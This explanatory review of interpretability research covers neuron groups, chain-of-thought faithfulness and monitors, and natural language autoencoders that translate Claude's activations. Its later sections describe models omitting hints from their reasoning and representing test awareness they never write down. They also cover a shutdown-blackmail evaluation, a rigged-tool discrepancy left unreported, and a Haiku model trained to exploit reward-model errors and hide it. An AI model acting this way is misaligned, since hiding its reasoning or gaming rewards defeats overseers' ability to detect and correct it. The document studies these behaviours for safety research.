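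These counts are for preserving all of a model's predictions over ordinary text, and a single prediction may depend on far fewer neurons. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) looked for small groups of neurons that a Llama model uses repeatedly. They recorded which neurons most influenced each prediction across 10 million prompts and grouped those that often appeared together.

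One group of six neurons, each in a different layer, makes the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". After "Diagnostic services play an", the model normally predicts "essential", but without these neurons it predicts "crucial". The researchers also tried keeping only these six neurons and four others that are active on most text, and switching off the rest of the 86,016 neurons in those layers. The predictions hardly changed. In this case, a person can read the whole contribution of six layers to one choice, and the intervention confirms the reading.

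Removing any one of the six neurons does almost no damage, because the others do the same job. An accurate description of a single neuron can therefore mislead readers about its importance, and testing neurons one at a time would miss the group.

Shilov and colleagues found thousands of such groups, for tasks such as closing brackets, copying names and multiplying. On new prompts, they could explain the contribution of at least one layer in this way 10.3 percent of the time, and of at least 12 of the model's 32 layers 3.3 percent of the time. Better methods may find more groups, but the researchers say some computations may depend on more than a few neurons. Recalling facts seems to be one example. Shone and Dunlap found that many neurons usually have to be changed to make a model get a fact wrong, though most of the neurons involved represent something related to the fact.

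Most of the objections to Cammarata's essay come from this gap between describing parts and explaining answers. Nanda calls the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He worries that people may understand some of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they understand all of it. In his deliberately absurd example, reported by Hindustan Times, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when active together with a neuron for socks. The binding problem is a simpler case, since active neurons for cats, dogs and chasing don't show who is chasing whom.

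*Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, reports two harsher verdicts on the essay. Potts dismissed it as little more than a hunch and said the underlying problems are as hard as before. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of leading models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field.

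Potts made his criticism before the technical paper appeared, and "a hunch" no longer fits the claim that descriptions can predict strong activations. His other complaint has held up better, since the paper on groups of neurons, also from Goodfire, leaves about 90 percent of prompts without even a partial explanation. Hilton's 0.01 percent and Cammarata's 90 percent are compatible because they measure different things. A person can know the main function of nearly every neuron and still know very little about how the neurons work together.

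Cammarata accepts some of this. He said that some people had taken his claims too far, that the news was not "a full solution", and that it is an open question how much combinations of neurons matter. He hopes progress will speed up as people understand more neurons, because each one narrows down what its neighbours can be doing, as in a crossword. That is possible, but the evidence so far comes from small groups of neurons with simple jobs.

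Neurons may also not be the best units to interpret in every network. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared neurons in AlexNet, an early image network, with principal components, the directions along which the network's activations vary most. The components gave more complete explanations, and people in a user study found them easier to interpret. In language models, *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2026) built features from small sets of neurons that are active together. These worked better than autoencoder features for steering a model's behaviour.

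The purpose of an explanation also matters. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) recalls that the field began partly to anticipate problems in untested situations. A description that fits ordinary text may fail in those situations, as a description of the Colorado neuron may fail when the text mentions a tornado. Before the essay appeared, Nanda said in an interview, quoted in *Interview: Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, that he saw no realistic way to understand enough of a model for robust guarantees.

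Less ambitious uses don't need a complete account. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons in open models by their descriptions and effects and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in a model. A few informative neurons can be enough to find a hidden behaviour, but an auditor would need to understand far more of the model to be sure that nothing was hidden in it.

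## Claude: written reasoning compared with translated internal states

Even a good description of a neuron covers only a tiny part of how a language model reaches an answer. Two kinds of text that anyone can read might explain more. Claude, Anthropic's language model, can write out its reasoning before it answers, and in 2026 Anthropic researchers trained copies of Claude to translate its activations into English. However, neither kind of text is guaranteed to be an accurate account of what produced the answer.

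### Writing as working memory

A chain of thought is the text a model writes while working on a problem, before its final answer. If someone asks for 17 × 24, a model might write that 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, then add these and answer 408. Developers train reasoning models to do this at length, mostly by rewarding correct final answers. They don't usually reward the text for being an accurate account of how the model works.

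The written reasoning is part of the computation because the model reads it as it goes along. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains that information in a transformer moves only upwards through the layers. A result from a high layer can get back to the low layers only if the model writes it as a token and then reads that token. Suppose a model has 60 layers and each layer counts as one step. Without writing anything, it can take at most 60 steps in a row, but by writing 100 tokens it can take about 6,000. A long enough calculation therefore has to pass through the text, which serves as the model's working memory.

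Much of the computation still happens in activations that the model never writes out. In the example, the text doesn't show how the model got from 17 × 4 to 68. When the model writes 408, it uses the activations it computed for the earlier tokens as well as the words themselves. A chain of thought is therefore a less complete record than MYCIN's history tree, which included every rule the program tried.

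Researchers can test whether a model uses a written step by changing it. If someone replaces 68 with 78 and the model then answers 418, it relied on that step. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an early study that tested Claude models by cutting their chains of thought short, inserting mistakes or rewording them. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, note that the answer often stays the same in such tests, which suggests that it did not depend on the altered steps. However, the answer may also stay the same because the model noticed the mistake and corrected it.

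### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

It is hard to tell whether a chain of thought omits a reason, because nobody knows all the model's real reasons. Researchers can get around this by giving the model a reason themselves and checking whether the chain of thought mentions it. Anthropic researchers did this in 2025 and concluded that a reasoning model's chain of thought doesn't always include the reasons behind its answer.

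*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) sets out how such a test works, using small language models. The model first answers a multiple-choice question. The researchers then ask again, but begin with a hint such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C", where C is an answer the model did not give. They count only the questions on which the model switches to C, because there the hint probably changed the answer. The score is

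(switches in which the reasoning mentions the hint) / (all switches to the hinted answer)

If the hint changes 200 of 1,000 answers and the reasoning mentions the hint in 50 of those 200 cases, the score is 25 percent.

The Anthropic experiment tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. According to *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), both models frequently left out what had driven their answers, and they mentioned some kinds of hint as little as 25 percent of the time. In the remaining cases, they argued for the answer without mentioning the hint.

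*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. This is partly right, because the hint may have tipped a close decision in which the considerations in the text may also have played a part. But the hint was the only thing the researchers changed, so an account that omits it can't explain why the model gave up its first answer.

Which text people see also matters. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* reports a keyword analysis in which models acknowledged a hint in 87.5 percent of their reasoning texts but only 28.6 percent of their final answers. Keywords are a crude measure, because a model can mention a hint without using it, but the gap is so large that someone who reads only the answer probably misses a lot.

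### When a model has to write things down

A model can copy a suggested answer without mentioning it, so hint experiments mostly measure a model's habit of thinking aloud. Korbak and colleagues distinguish this habit from the need to think aloud. If a task takes more consecutive steps than the model's layers can perform, some of the reasoning has to appear in the text. They expect this to apply to many of the most dangerous things an AI system could do, since these would take a lot of planning. They also point out that the text might contain only part of the relevant reasoning, and that nothing guarantees people can understand it, though models learn from human writing and tend to use words as people do.

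If they are right, chains of thought should be more informative about difficult tasks than about hints. The best evidence so far comes from OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), which describes 13 evaluations. In each, one language model, the monitor, tries to work out something about another, such as whether it used a hint or cheated on a programming task. Some use problems with only a few possible solutions, such as a mathematical problem that requires a particular theorem. Experts list the solutions, and the monitor has to identify the steps the other model took.

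In almost every setting, monitors that read the chain of thought did much better than monitors that saw only the model's actions and answers. They also did better when the model reasoned for longer. OpenAI found that a small model with more time to reason can roughly match a larger model that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor, though it uses more computing power and sometimes gives slightly worse answers. A clear exception was a test of whether models adjust their answers to please the user, where the chain of thought gave the monitor very little useful information.

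These results fit the idea that a text is more informative when the model depends on it. They don't prove it, because OpenAI did not separate tasks that are impossible without writing from tasks that are just easier with it. A longer text also gives the monitor more to read, whether or not the model needed all of it.

### Reasoning in vectors

Researchers have built models that pass a vector directly from one step of reasoning to the next and produce words only for the answer.

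Reasoning in vectors instead of words could be more efficient. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most about 17 bits of information, since 2¹⁷ is 131,072. A vector of several thousand numbers can hold far more, so the model may need fewer steps. It also uses no steps on words that only make a sentence grammatical, and it can keep several possibilities open instead of committing to one word.

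With no written reasoning to read, people would need probes and interventions like those used on Othello-GPT and GPT-OSS to find out what such a model did at each step between the question and the answer. Korbak and colleagues point out that the text is lost even if training doesn't encourage the model to hide anything. They suggest studying hybrid designs that reason partly in vectors and partly in words. More generally, the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes from tests of new models that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

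### From an activation to a text and back

Much of the reasoning may stay in activations, so researchers would like to read those too. A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation into features that someone then has to label. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) replaced the features with ordinary English.

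A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, consists of two language models. The verbalizer receives an activation and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor reads only these paragraphs and tries to produce the original activation. If h is the activation, V(h) the text and R the reconstructor, training reduces the average of

‖h − R(V(h))‖²

which is the squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one.

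Both models begin as copies of the model under study. The researchers prompt the verbalizer to describe a vector. The prompt contains a placeholder, where they insert the activation in place of the numbers that normally represent a word. The verbalizer writes several texts for each activation, and training makes it more likely to write the ones that lead to a better reconstruction. The reconstructor has only the layers up to the one the activation came from, and training adjusts it to bring its output closer to the original activation.

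The formula does not require readable English, and in some early runs the text became garbled while the reconstructions improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore gave both models some training before the main training. They asked Claude Opus 4.5 to read the beginnings of texts and guess what a language model would be "thinking about" at that point, then trained the verbalizer to write these guesses and the reconstructor to turn them into activations. During the main training, a penalty discourages the verbalizer from moving too far from this style.

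The score for the reconstructions is called the fraction of variance explained:

1 − (error of the reconstructions) / (error of always guessing the average activation)

For example, if always guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the reconstructions have an error of 0.15, the score is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. The NLAs typically scored 0.3 to 0.4 after preliminary training, and the finished NLAs for three Claude models scored 0.6 to 0.8.

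As the reconstructions improved, the texts also did better on five tests where the researchers could expect certain information to be in the activation. Some gains were small. For example, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 went from 83 to 86 percent on one classification test. A language model that saw the original input would probably do well on all five tests, so they compare stages of training and don't show that NLAs find anything people couldn't learn from the input.

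### A rhyme, some Russian and a rigged tool

Stronger evidence comes from cases in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked a translation by another method. In one, Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyme that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The translation of the model's activation at the end of this line, before it had written anything, mentioned a rabbit several times. The researchers edited the translation, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations, scaled the difference between them, and added it to the model's own activation.

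When the change was large enough, Opus 4.6 stopped ending the poem with "rabbit" and usually ended it with "mouse" or "house". The method succeeded only about half the time, and some of the poems were odd. Replacing the model's activation outright with the one rebuilt from the edited text did not change the rhyme. The translation had captured something that influenced the rhyme, but the researchers could not use this method to write a complete new plan into the model.

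The edit may also have simply made the word "mouse" more likely. Another experiment avoided this problem. Opus 4.6's instructions included a formula rewarding even numbers, and a user asked it for a random odd number. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the reward appeared in the translations. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the translation and added the difference as before, the model gave odd numbers more often.

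Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took this as evidence that the translation captures one of the model's beliefs. Šekrst and Geld answer that the added vector may work like an extra instruction saying that even numbers will be penalized. In that case the activation influences the choice, but we still don't know whether it is a belief, a record of the instructions or a tendency towards a certain answer. The behaviour was also fragile, and the researchers apparently could not reproduce it with the public version of Opus 4.6.

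Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in another language. In five such conversations, the language of the eventual answer kept appearing in the translations long before the model used it, while other foreign languages rarely appeared. In the most convincing case, which involved Russian, the model seemed fixed on the idea that the user was really a Russian speaker. The researchers therefore suspected that somebody had translated the questions in some training examples into English but left the answers in the original language. They searched for such examples and found them. The translations had led to a prediction about something outside the network, which anyone with access to the training data could check.

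In another case, Opus 4.6 had to use a tool to solve an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. According to the translations, it had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that answer. To check this, the researchers used attribution graphs, which estimate how much each sparse autoencoder feature contributes to an answer. A feature for "ends in 91" was active while the model read the problem, and it outweighed a feature for "ends in 92" from the tool's result.

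The translations also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive anyone. This reading is reasonable, but it shows how much interpretation a translation may still need.

### Whether Claude suspected a test

Anthropic used NLAs in its safety audit of Opus 4.6 before releasing the model. Such audits place Claude in simulated situations where it could do harm. If Claude recognizes the simulation, its good behaviour is weaker evidence of what it would do in reality. According to Anthropic's report on the model, as quoted by thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*, certain kinds of misbehaviour increased modestly when researchers suppressed the model's internal representations of being tested, especially cooperation with harmful instructions. The report adds that the model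 may consider whether a situation is a test as part of recognizing misuse, and that it might do so outside tests as well.

In one simulation, Claude learns that an engineer who plans to shut it down is having an affair, and could use this for blackmail. In the example Fraser-Taliente and colleagues discuss, Opus 4.6 decided against blackmail, and its written reasoning did not mention suspecting a test. But a translation of its activations read "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me."

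To measure this more systematically, the researchers translated the activations at 50 random tokens in each transcript. A language model graded the translations, and a transcript counted as test-aware if even one of the 50 mentioned a test. The researchers compared 16 evaluations with ordinary use of Claude. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives these figures:

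| Material | Transcripts with signs of test awareness |
|---|---|
| Tests of destructive actions while coding | 16% |
| SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark | 26% |
| Real conversations on Claude.ai | less than 1% |

In the tests of destructive actions, Claude never wrote that it suspected it was being tested. Ten of the 16 evaluations had signs of test awareness in more than 5 percent of transcripts, and in seven of those ten, Claude's own text contained none.

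One translation is enough to flag a transcript, so these percentages don't measure how strongly or how often Claude suspected a test. If mentions were spread evenly at random, three or four per thousand translations would flag 16 percent of transcripts. The same method flagged less than 1 percent of real conversations, so random mistakes by the grader can't explain the difference. Mistakes that are more common on test-like material could explain some of it.

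Because nobody can directly observe whether Claude believes it is being tested, the researchers changed things that ought to affect that belief. They rewrote the questions in 11 evaluations to look more like ordinary requests. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry problem became a message from someone trying to identify a compound they had just made. Signs of test awareness became less common or stayed the same in all 11, although several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance. The researchers also changed the model's activations directly, using a vector for test awareness. The signs increased when they added the vector and decreased when they subtracted it, on all six evaluations they tried.

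The increase after adding the vector is weak evidence, because it shows only that the verbalizer can detect the idea once someone has put it there. The decrease after subtracting it is more informative, since there must have been something to remove. But Šekrst and Geld object that none of these checks identifies the activation as a belief. A representation of artificial wording or of a benchmark's typical format would have changed in the same way.

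The objection is strongest for the benchmarks. One translation that counted as test-aware described the text as consistent with the format of SWE-bench, but a model can recognize the style of a well-known benchmark without concluding that it is being tested. The translation from the blackmail test is much closer to a suspicion of being tested. Overall, Opus 4.6 appears to have represented something related to being tested that it did not write down, but the evidence for calling this a belief is stronger in some tests than in others.

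The method can also miss the model's suspicion that it is being tested. In the blackmail test, the model's own text mentioned this suspicion more often than the translations did. The translations covered only fifty tokens of a reply several thousand tokens long, but even the translations of tokens right next to the written suspicion did not mention it. An NLA generates about 500 tokens for every activation, so translating a whole transcript soon becomes impractical.

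### How a false text can produce a good reconstruction

In most of these cases, other methods supported the translations. The score that NLAs are trained on could not have supported them, because a good reconstruction shows only that the text contains enough information to identify the activation. Text that makes false claims can also contain that information.

Šekrst and Geld illustrate this with a translation in which an activation responds to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the model is deciding to soften bad news. Those words alone may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right activation. If someone replaced the rest with a claim that the model was estimating the reader's social class, the score would change only to the extent that the new wording changed the rebuilt vector. Changing the activation itself could distinguish the two claims, because they imply different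 effects on the model's behavior.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a 2026 experiment, shows how untrue an explanation can be while still allowing the activation to be reconstructed. The experiment trained NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, and varied the guesses that Claude supplied for the preliminary training. In one version, every guess ended with a statement that Carthage must be destroyed. The main training removed this sentence within 100 rounds because it was the same for every activation and so didn't help identify any of them.

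In another version, Claude had to make every statement in its guesses false. After training, the NLA that began with these guesses had a reconstruction score of 0.68, almost as high as the 0.70 of an NLA that began with normal guesses. A language model judged only 0.7 percent of the first NLA's claims to be true of the original text, compared with 7.6 percent of the normal NLA's. The normal NLA's share of true claims had itself fallen from 21 percent to 7.6 percent during the main training, while its reconstructions improved.

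The false texts may have worked because they usually quoted the last word of the input correctly, and the reconstructor relies most on the paragraph about that word. False statements can also follow a regular pattern related to the subject, which the reconstructor learns to use. Training therefore removes uninformative statements, like the one about Carthage, but keeps informative ones even when they are false.

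Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, examined a published NLA for the same small model. He changed 1,517 specific claims one at a time, and only about 2 percent of the changes made the reconstruction noticeably worse. This is a lower bound, because the test misses many claims that matter. Even so, the reconstruction score seems to depend on the general subject, since rewording a whole text did little harm but masking its content words ruined the reconstruction. Specific facts were also harder to recover from the activations with a probe. A verbalizer may often invent details because the activation doesn't contain the real ones.

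Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, used a reconstructor to judge which of two texts better matched an activation. It ranked the text written for that activation above texts about other conversations in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was the same text with one claim made false, it ranked the original higher only 60.2 percent of the time. With 35 cases and a standard error of 6.7 points, this is hard to distinguish from the 50 percent expected by chance. The result may be a little too pessimistic, because the experiment treated the autoencoder's original text as true, and such texts contain many false claims.

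### The errors in Claude's own translations

The NLA for Opus 4.6 was more accurate than those for the small model, but it also invented things. In the rhyming example, it referred to a line about a white jacket, but the input had no such line. Given a passage on Korean historical records, it named a source that the passage did not mention. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* cites Anthropic's accuracy figures as 64 percent for claims about themes, 28 percent for claims about people and other named things, and 24 percent for details.

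Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed about the same during training. They also found that, on average, deleting a single true claim damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, and deleting a false claim on a related subject did more damage than deleting an unrelated false claim. The pattern was too noisy to settle whether any single claim was true. Šekrst and Geld think the pattern reflects closeness to the subject more than truth, which would explain why deleting related false claims did more damage.

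The researchers also checked whether the text hid information, for example in the order of its points. They reworded the translations, shuffled the points and translated them into French, and the reconstructions got only slightly worse. The NLAs therefore seem to rely mostly on the ordinary meaning of the words, even when the statements are false.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading translations for their themes and giving more weight to claims that recur at several nearby tokens, because those claims were more often true. But they could check only claims about the input, which they compared with the original text. Nobody has shown that recurring claims about the model's thinking are also more reliable. A verbalizer that tends to mistranslate a certain kind of activation could make the same mistake at every token.

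Psychologists have seen this problem in people. In a 2005 experiment that Šekrst and Geld describe, participants chose the more attractive of two faces, and the researchers sometimes secretly swapped the photographs. Many participants did not notice and gave reasons for choosing a face they had rejected. The researchers knew these explanations were wrong because they had recorded the real choice, but there is usually no such record for checking a claim about Claude's thoughts.

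### Using the translations as leads

An unreliable translation can still help an investigator decide where to look. Anthropic tested this with a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to have a hidden motive. Its training included documents about a made-up study of mistakes in reward models, the programs that grade answers during training. The model learned to exploit these supposed mistakes, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal this. An AI agent then had to find the common cause of the odd behaviour.

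According to Anthropic, agents with an NLA succeeded 12 to 15 percent of the time without access to the training data, compared with less than 3 percent for agents that had other tools for studying the model's internals but no NLA. The results also depended on the layer, as NLAs for a later layer mentioned some of the individual habits but not the motive behind them.

The successful texts also may not have come entirely from the activations. The verbalizer began as a copy of the model with the hidden motive, so its own weights already contained information about the invented study. It could have added some of that information when an activation contained only a hint of it. This hardly matters to an auditor, because the audited model contains the same information, but it does matter to someone who wants to know whether the motive influenced one particular answer.

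*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a method meant to make translations easier to check. It first turns an activation back into something like the text the model was reading, which people can inspect, and then has a separate language model answer questions about that text. This recovered the gist up to 17.1 percentage points more often than the best earlier method, and details up to 9.3 points more often. But the method is aimed at what the model read, and it is harder to find out what the model did with that text.

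Dingeto instead trained the model under study so that a simple probe could read chosen facts from its activations, which lets people check the verbalizer's claims about those facts. On a small language model, an independent probe's scores separated true claims from false ones with an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.82 without the extra training. The method works only for facts chosen in advance, so it could not have led anyone to the faulty Russian training data.

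Anthropic recommends confirming a translation by independent methods before fully trusting it. Šekrst and Geld reply that this advice is easiest to follow where people need it least. Researchers could check the rhyme by changing an activation and the Russian answers by searching the training data. They could check the hidden motive only because other researchers had put it there, and with an ordinary model they would have no known motive to compare with the translation.
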